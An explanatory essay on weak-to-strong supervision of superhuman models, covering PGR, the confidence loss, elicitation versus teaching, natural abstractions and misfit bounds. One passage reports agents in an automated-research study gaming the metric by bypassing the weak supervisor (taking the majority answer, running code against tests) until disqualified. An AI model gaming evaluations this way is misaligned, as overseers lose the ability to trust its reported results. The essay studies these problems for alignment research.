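# What weak-to-strong elicitation gains imply for supervising superhuman models

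## What is weak-to-strong supervision, and what does an elicitation-only gain mean?

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a more capable AI model, the student, on labels from a less capable supervisor. Researchers study it because they expect people to become the less capable supervisor. Developers now steer language models largely by having people rate answers and training the model to give the kind of answer they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Nobody could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. People could still label the model's output, but many of the labels would be wrong,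 and they wouldn't know which.

Burns and his colleagues at OpenAI used a small model to stand in for the human rater and a large model to stand in for the future system. They trained the large model on the small model's labels, and it usually outperformed the small model. The usual explanation is that the large model learned nothing new from the labels, which only drew out knowledge it already had. Researchers dispute both whether this explanation is right and whether it carries over to models with more knowledge than any person. If both are true, people may be able to train such models well even if some of their judgments are wrong.

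### Terms

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The result is a base model, which continues text well but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, usually for one task or style of behaviour. In reinforcement learning, each of the model's outputs receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

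As a model processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. When those numbers encode a feature of the input, such as whether a film review is favourable, the model has an internal representation of that feature. A linear probe is a simple way to look for one. Researchers freeze the model, collect its activations on many inputs, and fit a classifier that uses only a weighted sum of them. If the weighted sum separates true statements from false ones, the activations already contained information about truth in an easily readable form.

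Salience is how readily training or prompting picks out one feature of the model over others. It matters because labels almost always fit more than one rule, and the model is more likely to adopt a more salient rule. Researchers have no agreed measure of salience, and Burns and colleagues list finding a good definition among their open questions.

### The experiment

The models were base models from the GPT-4 family, with the same general architecture and pretraining data, and they spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. (When the paper speaks of a "GPT-2-level" supervisor it means a small member of this family, not the actual GPT-2.)

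The experiments used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 standard natural language processing (NLP) datasets, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, converted to yes-or-no questions so that guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model has to name the best next move. The third was reward modelling on OpenAI's ChatGPT data, in which the model predicts which of two replies to a user the human rater preferred.

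For each task the procedure runs as follows.

1. Train the weak supervisor. Fine-tune a small model on one half of the training data, with correct labels.
2. Produce weak labels. Run the small model on the other half, which it has never seen, and keep its predictions. For the NLP tasks these are probabilities, such as 70% yes.
3. Train the student. Fine-tune a large model on that second half, with only the weak labels to go by.
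4. Train the strong ceiling. Fine-tune the same large model on correct labels, to estimate what it can do.

The researchers then score all three models against correct answers on a held-out test. The performance gap recovered (PGR) puts the three scores together:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60% on the test, the student 70%, and the ceiling 80%. The student beat its supervisor by 10 points and would have beaten it by 20 if trained on correct labels, so PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling.

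PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling 62%, PGR is 0.5, and a one-point change in the student's score changes PGR by 0.5.

The PGR formula also leaves out how well the large model did before fine-tuning, so a student can have a positive PGR and still be worse than it was at the start. Something close to this happened in the chess experiments, where some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. The weak labels had in effect hidden ability that the model already showed.

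### What the students recovered

The student beat its supervisor in virtually every setting. This was not obvious in advance, because training on weak labels rewards a student for matching its supervisor, errors included, and a student that copied perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

The gain depended heavily on the task. On the NLP datasets, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap, and larger students recovered more than smaller ones. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. But for any given supervisor, chess PGR fell as the student grew, which is a bad sign for supervising very large models. On reward modelling, students usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20% even when the two models were close in compute.

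That last figure deserves more weight than its place in the headlines suggests, because reward modelling is the only one of the three tasks that developers use to steer their products. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without better methods.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested several ways to increase the performance gap recovered (PGR). In chess, it helped to have each model label data for a slightly larger one. In reward modelling, it helped to fine-tune the student first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, which added about 10 to 20 points of PGR. The largest improvement came on the NLP tasks, from adding an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective. For the widest gap tested, between the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from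 about 25% to nearly 80%.

None of these methods worked in every setting in the 2023 results. More recently, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better weak-to-strong methods, with a small open model as supervisor and a somewhat larger one as student. On a dataset of chat preferences, the Claude agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had spent seven days tuning earlier methods. The agents' best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), the technical account of this work, adds that one of the agents' top ideas gained only half a point, which is within the noise, when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure. A PGR near 1 is therefore now attainable on a small test bed, but that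 does not show that the problem is solved at scale.

### The confidence loss

The confidence loss is worth writing out, because it is a bet on elicitation in the form of an equation:

$$L_{\text{conf}}(f) = (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here *f(x)* is the probability that the student gives to "yes" on input *x*, and *f_w(x)* is the weak label. *f̂_t(x)* is the student's own prediction rounded to 1 if *f(x)* is above a threshold *t*, and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a predicted probability that misses its target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts relative to the weak label. Over the first fifth of training, the team raised α from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the rest. They set *t* for each batch so that exactly half its examples were rounded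 to "yes", to match their balanced datasets.

For example, suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, the threshold is below 0.8, and α is 0.75. Ordinary fine-tuning uses 0.3 as the target, which pushes the student towards "no". The confidence loss uses a blended target of 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student still answers "yes", with a slightly higher probability.

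The extra term therefore rewards the student for being more certain of whatever it already leans towards, even where the label disagrees. The term doesn't depend on the true answer, so it pushes a student that leans the wrong way further in that direction. A gain as large as the one on the NLP tasks makes sense only if the student was right much more often than the labels when the two disagreed. That is decent evidence of prior knowledge on those tasks. It is no reason to expect the same on a task where the student's first inclination is worse, and on some of the datasets the loss had little effect or did harm.

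### Eliciting and teaching

An elicitation-only gain is an improvement that comes only from drawing out what the student already knew. For example, one of the NLP datasets consists of simple science questions, each with a proposed answer that the model has to mark as correct or incorrect. A base model may have learned the relevant chemistry in pretraining and still do badly, because nothing indicates that its task is to judge answers rather than, say, continue the text in the style of a quiz. A modest number of labels can make the task clear without containing any chemistry. The chemistry in this example is latent knowledge, meaning knowledge that a model holds or uses internally but does not report by default.

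If a model doesn't already know the chemistry, the supervisor has to teach it through the labels, and the model learns their systematic mistakes too. When the supervisor is only eliciting what the model already knows, the labels can contain many mistakes, as long as they fit the intended task better than they fit competing tasks. Weak human labels might therefore be enough to supervise superhuman models that already know the answers people care about, but the results with small supervisors are much less reassuring if the models don't know those answers.

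The case for elicitation in the original paper rests partly on intuition: a model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code follows the user's instructions. There is some direct evidence as well. On seven of the NLP tasks the researchers put five correctly labelled examples into the prompt and did no training at all, and for the largest models this was often about as good as full fine-tuning. Five examples can't teach anyone much science. (The models may have met similar questions in pretraining, which raises a separate doubt about how far the result travels.)

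A student beating its supervisor does not establish elicitation, because random label errors tend to cancel out over many examples, and a student can outperform its labels simply by averaging over them. When Burns and colleagues randomly flipped correct labels until they were as inaccurate as a weak model's, a linear probe trained on them was substantially more accurate than the labels were. Real supervisors make more systematic mistakes, but some of a gain can still come from random errors cancelling out.

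A high PGR can also come from agents exploiting shortcuts. In the Anthropic study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the student to pick that answer. On a coding task, an agent ran the code against tests. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Such scores don't depend on the weak labels or latent knowledge, and the researchers could not have detected this from the PGR alone.

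Accuracy, in short, is a poor instrument for telling elicitation from teaching. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make the point in general terms: both can start from the same score and both can improve with more data, so a latent ability and an absent one may look identical from outside. They propose to count how much information training takes from the labels. Show the model its training examples one at a time, note its loss on each label before it learns from that label, and subtract the average loss of the finished model on new data. The sum over all *n* examples is the excess description length (EDL):

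$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big]$$

In elicitation, the total information should be small relative to the improvement, and each further example should add less. In teaching, the total is large, and the amount each example adds may rise for a while as the model combines the parts of a new skill. Donoway and colleagues report that, in companion experiments, training a model in a skill beforehand changed a later task from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern and cut the information it needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. They acknowledge that the measure depends on the training algorithm and that it tracks how well a model predicts but not how it does so.

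A cruder test measures how little of a model has to change to produce a behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied this test to Gemma3-27b-it, an open model from Google with a known hidden tendency to express distress. The fine-tuning changed only a small add-on to the model's weights. Updating 5% of the add-on's parameters brought out the distress about as fully as updating all of them, while two control behaviours, answering English questions in modern Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, needed at least 25%. The result fits the idea that eliciting a latent behaviour takes a smaller change than teaching a new one. But the controls also draw on old abilities, since Gemma can presumably write Greek already and can certainly mention birds. The difference between latent and new behaviours therefore seems to be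 one of degree.

### What the strong ceiling leaves out

Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling, intuitively, as "everything the strong model knows", but in practice it is the score that one training method reached with one set of correct labels on one test. Their own results show that this score can shift considerably. On a subset of the NLP tasks, a linear probe on the untouched model averaged 72% when trained with correct labels, while full fine-tuning with correct labels averaged 82%. Anyone who had only the probe would have put the ceiling ten points too low. In reward modelling, the extra round of training on conversation text raised both the ceiling and the student's score, although it used no preference labels. That round may have taught the model something, or the first ceiling may have missed ability the model already had, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

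So a PGR of 1 means that the student scores as well after training on weak labels as it does after training on correct ones. In the example with the 80% ceiling, the model's activations might hold enough to answer 90% of the questions, even though fine-tuning on correct labels never gets it past 80%. A better weak-to-strong method that lifted the student from 70% to 80% would then raise PGR to 1 and still leave the last ten points unelicited. PGR also leaves out any knowledge the test doesn't cover.

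The ceiling can also be too high a measure of what can be elicited, because training on correct labels may give the model knowledge it did not have. In that case, a PGR of 0.5 need not mean that weak supervision missed half of the gain available from elicitation.

Researchers may disagree about where the ceiling belongs on today's test beds, but they have the correct labels needed to train a ceiling model. Those labels do not exist for work that people cannot check, so researchers cannot run step four of the experiment or compute a PGR.

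## What are the optimistic and pessimistic readings?

PGR can't be measured on work that people cannot check, so the case for weak supervision of that work has to rest on an argument. On the optimistic reading, a model with superhuman abilities already has the knowledge people need from it, and weak labels only have to elicit that knowledge. Pessimists think at least one step of this argument fails for the models that matter most.

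### The optimistic argument

It takes four premises to get from the intuition of Burns and colleagues about code-writing models to a model that people can supervise.

1. The model needs the relevant concept to perform its task. It can't reliably write code to order without some grasp of whether code does what the order asks.
2. The concept is present in a form that training can reach. Somewhere in the activations there is a fairly simple feature for "this code follows the instructions", and fine-tuning can connect it to the model's answers.
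3. Weak labels fit the concept better than they fit its rivals, by enough to outweigh any head start the rivals have. A rival is any other feature that would account for many of the same labels, such as "this code looks tidy".
4. What training reaches extends to cases that no person can judge. A model that has learned to apply the concept to short programs goes on applying the same concept to a million lines.

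If all four hold, people can label short programs imperfectly and still get a model that judges enormous ones correctly. Someone who accepts only three of them can still reject the conclusion.

### Is the concept there to find?

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a truth-like feature without using any labels. Their method attaches each of two possible answers to a question, then fits a linear probe to be confident and consistent across the pair, giving one answer a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. On average, this was about 4% more accurate than asking the model directly.

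Collin Burns, the first author, argued the same year that much stronger language models would have such a feature too. Text that has been true so far will probably continue to be true, so tracking truth helps a model predict text, much as tracking the mood of a film review helps it predict the rest of the review. He then imagined showing a far stronger model a series of questions that no human can answer, each followed by its correct answer. If the model knew the answer to the next question in any reasonable sense, he expected it to continue correctly, which would require it to represent which answers are right. He estimated a roughly 75–80% chance that such a model would represent the truth of statements beyond human knowledge, or that developers could easily modify it to do so.

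Burns said explicitly that the 2022 experiments did not show this. He worried, among other things, that a model might hold superhuman beliefs without ever connecting them to language, like a game-playing program whose concepts have no link to words. A reader who replied to him thought the hypothesis depended mainly on whether "report the truth" is easier to extract from the model than "use what you know to give the answer that scores best". That reader still gave the hypothesis better than even odds, so the two disagreed mostly in degree.

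A model that needs a concept may still not represent it in a usable form. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the example of a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they did, so it would contain all the facts about their values, but nobody could point to the part that represents those values. Trees would be just as hard to locate in a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest. Yet many real neural networks trained only to predict have a single neuron, or a single direction in their activations, that responds to trees.

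John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, explains this with what he calls natural abstractions. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree make no difference to anything far away, because noise drowns them out. A short summary carries nearly everything that does make a difference, and a predictor with limited capacity does better to work with the summary. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the idea into three claims:

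- For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds the information that matters at a distance.
- These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- A wide variety of minds and machines learn approximately the same summaries.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the concepts people care about will often be present in a form that training can reach (premise 2). Wentworth presented it as an empirical claim that researchers still lacked the tools to test. In comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader found it more plausible for trees than for justice, since human ideas of justice depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. "Follows the user's instructions" probably falls between the two, because it depends partly on how the code behaves and partly on what a person meant.

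### How weak labels select a concept

Suppose people label each of 1,000 programs as following its instructions or not, and 70% of the labels are correct. The model has two features that could explain the labels. One is truth, or whether the program follows its instructions, and the other is a rival that agrees with truth on 60% of the programs. Suppose also that the labelling errors are unrelated to either feature.

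Truth then matches 70% of the labels. The rival matches a label when it agrees with truth and the label is right, or when it disagrees with truth and the label is wrong:

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

So truth matches about 700 labels and the rival about 540. Luck is very unlikely to close that gap. The two features differ on about 400 programs, where truth should match about 280 labels, with a standard deviation of about 9. It would fall behind the rival only if it matched fewer than 200. Even if a model contained a thousand such rivals, the labels would still be enough to identify truth.

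That is why optimists can be relaxed about labels with many mistakes in them. But the example has two generous assumptions.

It assumes that the rival often differs from truth. If the two agree on 99% of the programs, they differ on only 10 of the 1,000, and the labels can be expected to match truth on 7 of those 10. The rival then has about a 15% chance of matching at least as many labels. Even when truth matches more labels, the margin is only a handful, which may not outweigh the advantage of a rival that is more salient to begin with. Wentworth, in the same comments, gave a reason to expect few such close rivals. He thinks natural abstractions are roughly discrete, with no two of them arbitrarily close together, which would explain how one person can learn what another means by a word from a few examples. He added that this works only if both people already have the concept, so someone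 with no concept of snow won't get it from a few uses of the word.

The example also makes a more doubtful assumption, that the errors are unrelated to the rival. Suppose the rival is "looks right to a hurried reviewer", which agrees with truth on 800 of the 1,000 programs. Suppose hurried reviewers label 650 of those 800 correctly, but only 50 of the 200 programs whose appearance is misleading. Their labels are still 70% correct overall, so truth matches 700 of them, as before, but the rival now matches 650 + 150 = 800. Training will favour the rival, and collecting more labels of the same kind will strengthen the preference. Whatever their overall accuracy, the labels favour truth only if they are right more than half the time on the cases where truth and the rival differ.

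Burns and colleagues saw the same thing in practice. They made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error, and how well the students generalised varied widely between sets. In a test on science questions, they built supervisors from a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce every mistake. The student hardly improved on these supervisors, unlike the probe they trained on randomly flipped labels.

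Wentworth anticipated this difficulty in *Alignment By Default*. He wrote that the labels have to be good enough to point to the real concept but noisy enough that the model can't do better by learning how people produced them, and he warned that such labels may not exist.

### From cases people can judge to cases they can't

Labels come from cases that people can at least attempt to judge, but a model could learn a concept that differs from the truth only outside that range. For example, it could learn to predict whether a careful expert would find no fault with a program, rather than whether the program follows the instructions. These agree on almost all short programs, so no number of labels on short programs will reliably separate them, but they could differ often on programs with a million lines.

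Collin Burns proposed a way to tell such features apart without labels. He expected a model to have only a few truth-like features, perhaps two to eight, and thought researchers could list them by searching the activations for every feature that is logically consistent. They could then test each one on questions that only a superhuman model can answer. A feature for what people would say should come out near 50/50, since people don't know, while a feature for what the model itself believes should come out far from 50/50. But people are often confident about things they are in no position to judge. On those questions both features would be far from 50/50, and the test would not distinguish them.

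The little direct evidence on moving from easy cases to hard ones is mixed. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers to chess puzzles that human players find easy, then tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or above, which is roughly expert level. The models did about as well on the hard puzzles as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. In the NLP tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the full test. The chess result is more worrying because training failed to elicit more skill on hard puzzles even though all the labels were correct. Premise 4 therefore needs its own support, even where weak labels have selected the right concept on easy cases.

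### Three pessimistic claims

The first pessimistic claim is that the knowledge is in the model, in terms people would recognise, but is not salient. This denies premise 3. A rival is salient enough at the start, or fits the supervisor's errors well enough, that weak labels bring out the rival instead. The student might still beat its supervisor, since a rival can be more accurate than the labels. Researchers worry most about a human simulator, a rival that answers by predicting what the supervisor would say and can in principle match every label. (The term comes from the eliciting latent knowledge report, a theoretical study of how to get a model to report what it knows.) Burns and colleagues expect future models to have salient representations of human behaviour, because they learn from so much human text, whereas their own students may never have learned the features needed to imitate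 a small language model. Correct labels on the disputed cases would fix the problem, so on a test bed low salience should appear as a gap between the student and the ceiling.

Other pessimists expect the model's knowledge to be in concepts humans don't have, which denies premise 2. A model might predict very accurately how software behaves by using distinctions that have no human names, with no simple combination of them that amounts to "follows the user's instructions". Stronger versions of this view also deny premise 1, because such a model would not need the human concept to make its predictions. Training on weak labels would then select whichever combination of the model's own concepts came closest. This combination might match the human concept on programs like the labelled ones but differ from it on unfamiliar ones. Correct labels would not prevent that unless they covered the unfamiliar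 cases too.

In the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter pointed out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that people today may be just as far behind a superintelligent system on some concept it finds obvious. The same commenter distinguished the claim that useful abstractions exist from the claim that they are unique, and noted that only uniqueness would mean that people and machines use the same ones. Another commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress against an imagined third island. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, even though they and the navigators had the same kind of brain and could talk to each other.

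A pessimist can also accept that capable systems converge. Some critics expect very powerful AI systems to end up with models of the world that resemble one another but differ from the human one.

The third claim is that the knowledge is absent from pretraining. This is easy to confuse with the claim that the model lacks the knowledge, which has very different consequences.

Later training can add knowledge that no document contains. For example, a model that practises by writing and running programs may learn that a certain design fails under heavy load, even if nobody has written this down. A model can also work out things during pretraining that no single text states. In such cases all four premises might still hold, and weak labels might still elicit the knowledge. But the pessimist can discount most of the evidence for this, because the models in today's experiments may have seen the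 answers, or something close to them, in their pretraining data. Burns and colleagues think such knowledge will probably be harder to elicit, though they offer this as an intuition. In their one experiment on the question, which used image models that had never seen a category label, weak labels recovered roughly 40% to 60% of the gap. This result is encouraging, but the categories were ordinary human ones.

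If the model lacks the knowledge altogether, either premise 1 is false or the model is less capable than its output suggests. The student then has to learn the task from the labels, including their systematic mistakes, and it can't learn more than the labels contain about cases the supervisor doesn't understand.

### Who holds which view

Burns and colleagues represent the optimistic reading, but they list the naturalness of the needed concepts as an assumption of their plan, not as a finding. They assume that a future superhuman model will have some concept, such as honesty, that extends to new cases in the way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does, and that this concept will be natural enough to the model for people to elicit it. This assumption covers both premise 2 and premise 4.

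Burns and colleagues list five more assumptions. First, base models will be intelligent without having long-term goals of their own, so they won't be deceiving anyone when elicitation starts. Second, the elicited concepts will survive heavy optimisation, or won't have to. Third, somewhat superhuman models will be around for long enough to help solve the problem for stronger ones. Fourth, those models will be capable enough to help bridge a gap of perhaps four orders of magnitude in effective computing power. Fifth, nobody will need to settle the hard philosophical questions about human values beforehand. The researchers do not think these assumptions are necessarily valid, and they call for work to test them or make them true.

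Wentworth is known as the advocate of natural abstractions, but he is hard to classify as an optimist or a pessimist. In *Alignment By Default* he gave a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values. If they do, he thought there was only a 10–20% chance that training on human data would select it, and he gave the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term. So even in 2020 he thought the concept would probably be there, and most of his doubt was about whether labels would select it. Values are a harder target than whether code follows instructions, so his numbers don't carry over directly to that case. He later gave at least an 85% chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but remained less sure about values themselves.

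In this debate, the view that AI systems will use alien concepts is mainly associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk from superhuman AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to use concepts fundamentally different from human ones, at least in the places that matter. Wentworth says he was not trying to state the view as Yudkowsky would. *Natural Abstractions* (2023) proves theorems about the hypothesis and formalises several of Wentworth's results, but it also criticises the research programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

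The optimists have since produced stronger results on ordinary tasks. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner, Collin Burns and colleagues, 2025) drew skills out of pretrained models without any labels. Its method was competitive with training on human labels at recognising common misconceptions, checking solutions to maths problems and judging which replies are helpful. It also produced a chat assistant that did better than a similar one trained with human supervision. This is good evidence that models already hold some human concepts in a form training can reach. But people can judge all of these tasks themselves, so the result barely changes the case for premise 4.

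## What do the mathematical results assume about the student's knowledge?

A theorem holds wherever its assumptions do, so a proof about weak supervision could in principle cover work that people can't check. Since 2024, theorists have proved in a range of simplified settings that a student will outperform its supervisor. Most of these proofs assume the student already has some usable grasp of the truth, which is roughly the optimists' second premise.

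### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study tasks where the model predicts a number, such as a quality score for a program. Pretraining has given the student a fixed way of turning each input into a list of features, and fine-tuning only chooses how to combine them. The student picks the combination that comes closest to the teacher's labels. Some disagreement usually remains, and they call it the misfit. If every error is an average squared difference, then

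$$\text{student error} \le \text{teacher error} - \text{misfit}$$

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student still disagrees with the teacher's labels by 0.10 after training, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The proof that a student does better by failing to fit its labels is geometric. Each possible set of predictions is a point in space. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the reachable point nearest the teacher. If the truth is also reachable, the line from student to teacher and the line from student to truth meet at a right angle or wider, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality. For a student that takes weighted sums of its features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the bound is exact. The teacher's error of 0.30 then splits into 0.20 that the student can express and so copies, and 0.10 that it can't express and so drops.

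So the student's whole gain over its teacher comes from the teacher's mistakes that it cannot reproduce. A student that could reproduce them all would fit the teacher's labels perfectly and gain nothing. Burns and colleagues saw nearly this result when they built supervisors from the student's own features.

The bound places no conditions on the teacher, whose mistakes can be as systematic as you like. The conditions are on the student:

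- Error is squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, with a different measure of misfit.
- If the student can use two combinations of features, it can also use any weighted average of them. This is true when fine-tuning adjusts only the last linear layer, but not in general when it adjusts the whole network.
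- The student finds the best fit to the teacher over all inputs, not just over a sample.
- Some combination of the student's features equals the truth.

The last condition matters most, and a supervisor can't tell from weak labels whether it holds. If it did hold for superhuman models, the bound would be very useful, because measuring the misfit takes no correct labels. A supervisor who saw the student disagree by 0.10 could conclude that the student is at least 0.10 better, even on work nobody can check.

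Suppose the student would have an error of ε even if it combined its features in the best possible way. Charikar and colleagues prove that the bound then loosens by a term of order √ε, plus terms that shrink as the number of labels grows. Because of the square root, even a small ε can loosen the bound substantially. For a student that takes weighted sums of its features, the extra term can be as large as 2√(misfit × ε). With a misfit of 0.10 and an ε of 0.01, that is about 0.06, which cancels most of the guaranteed gain. At an ε of 0.025, no guaranteed gain is left.

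When ε is 0.10, the student's error can reach 0.40, which is worse than the teacher's. This happens when the teacher was right about the part of the labels that the student couldn't express. The misfit is 0.10 in this case too, so a supervisor who sees only the disagreement can't tell a student that has dropped its teacher's mistakes from one that lacks the concept its teacher was using. Charikar and colleagues suggest that the teachers with the largest misfit best elicit what a strong model knows, but that reading is fair only if the strong model can express the truth.

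### Mistakes that are costly to copy

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses a condition called expansion to explain why a capable student would fail to fit its teacher's mistakes. Roughly, the inputs that the teacher labels wrongly must have many close neighbours that it labels correctly. If the student also tends to give neighbours the same answer, copying a mistake makes it get some of those neighbours wrong, which raises its training loss.

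Lang and colleagues give an example in which a crude teacher labels film reviews. The teacher calls a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words, match the teacher perfectly and learn nothing else. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear probe on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents passages of similar meaning in similar ways.

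On negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% across five training runs. On positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student at most 35%. Expansion, estimated from paraphrases of the reviews, was much stronger for the negative reviews (0.85 against 0.50), and the bound allowed for the student to correct the teacher's errors only on those. The results matched the theory in both cases, but this is one small experiment.

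Expansion requires less of the student than the misfit bound does, because the student doesn't have to be able to express the truth exactly. It does require that inputs the student treats as similar mostly have the same true answer. SentenceBERT got this property from pretraining, but the word-counter lacks it.

Whether the condition holds also depends on the teacher's mistakes. In the earlier hurried reviewer example, programs that look right but are wrong probably resemble one another, so the neighbours of a mislabelled program would often be mislabelled too. A student could then copy the reviewer's mistakes with little penalty. Lang and colleagues show how to estimate expansion from a finite sample, but the estimate requires correct labels to identify the teacher's mistakes.

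### Proofs that start from latent knowledge

Some mathematical models represent the student's knowledge explicitly. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) describes the strong student as a weighted mixture of latent concepts, one of which is the target. The weak teacher uses the right concept but applies it badly.

In the running example, the concept is talking like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the small model Falcon 7B answers in a pirate's voice that it was John Wayne, but it was Paul Newman. The strong student should pick up the pirate style but rely on its own knowledge for facts.

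Somerstep and colleagues prove that ordinary fine-tuning on a biased teacher's labels leaves the student somewhere between its original behaviour and the teacher's. Neither is the target, so some error remains however many labels there are, though the student can still outperform its teacher. They propose a method called refinement, which puts some of the weak teacher's examples in the strong model's prompt, has the model answer new questions, and trains it on those answers. With other pirate examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 named Paul Newman in a pirate's voice.

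Their theorem shows where the latent knowledge comes in. Part of the bound on the refined student's error is

$$\sum_{k \neq k^*} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\, e^{-\rho m}$$

Here α_k* is the weight the strong model initially gives to the target concept, the other α's are the weights of its rivals, *m* is the number of examples in the prompt, and ρ is larger for better teachers. With ρ = 0.1, bringing this term down to 0.01 takes about 92 examples if the target starts with a weight of 0.01, and about 138 if it starts with a weight of 0.0001. So a concept that is present but far from salient needs only some extra examples. If the target's initial weight is zero, the term is infinite and no number of examples is enough.

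The theorem also assumes that the teacher's errors don't favour any rival concept in the student. This excludes cases like a hurried reviewer whose mistakes match a "looks right" feature, so Somerstep and colleagues assume much of the optimists' third premise as well as the second.

Their experiments support the warning about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on weak models' solutions to maths problems often made it substantially worse at maths, while refinement improved it. With the newer GPT-4o-mini, refinement still beat fine-tuning but improved the model only slightly. They argue that weak-to-strong generalisation has truly occurred only if the student beats the same strong model given no weak supervision. This is a stricter test than a positive PGR, and a better one for anyone deciding whether to use weak labels at all.

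*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives the most detailed account of elicitation so far, and it assumes less prior knowledge than Somerstep and colleagues do. Each task corresponds to one direction in a high-dimensional space. The student has learned from pretraining which small region, or subspace, contains the direction for each task, but not the direction itself. Training on the weak model's outputs then finds the direction, and the number of examples needed depends on the size of the subspace, not the whole space. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a subspace of 128, the student's features reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target, where 1 is perfect, and its features for another task stayed intact.

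"Elicitation" slightly overstates what happens here, because the student's prior knowledge only narrowed the search and the teacher supplied the rest. Awano and Suzuki assume that the weak model is already closely aligned with the target direction, and they don't guarantee that the student will get any closer to it than the weak model's errors allow. They say the student surpasses its teacher in the sense that it learns the task while keeping other abilities the teacher never had. That would matter a great deal in practice, but it doesn't show that the student will answer correctly when its supervisor is wrong. They also analyse only the student's internal features, not the final layer that turns those features into answers.

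The theorems described so far assume that the student has knowledge or a helpful representation, and they show how weak labels could draw on it. They are therefore not evidence that a superhuman model will have either, so someone who doubts that it will can accept all of them.

### Gains with nothing to elicit

A student without prior knowledge can outperform its teacher when random errors in the teacher's labels cancel out. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can also do so when it is much larger than its teacher and its training on the teacher's labels stops early. Both models are two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer, so training adjusts only the output weights. Neither model is pretrained or has latent knowledge.

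Early stopping helps because a network learns some patterns faster than others. In an idealised version of this training, the student has copied a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of a pattern by time *t*, where ψ is the speed at which it learns that pattern. Suppose the student learns the truth at speed 1 and the teacher's stray errors at speed 0.01. At time 5 it has copied 99% of what the teacher got right and 5% of the errors. If training continues, it copies the rest of the errors too and ends up no better than its teacher.

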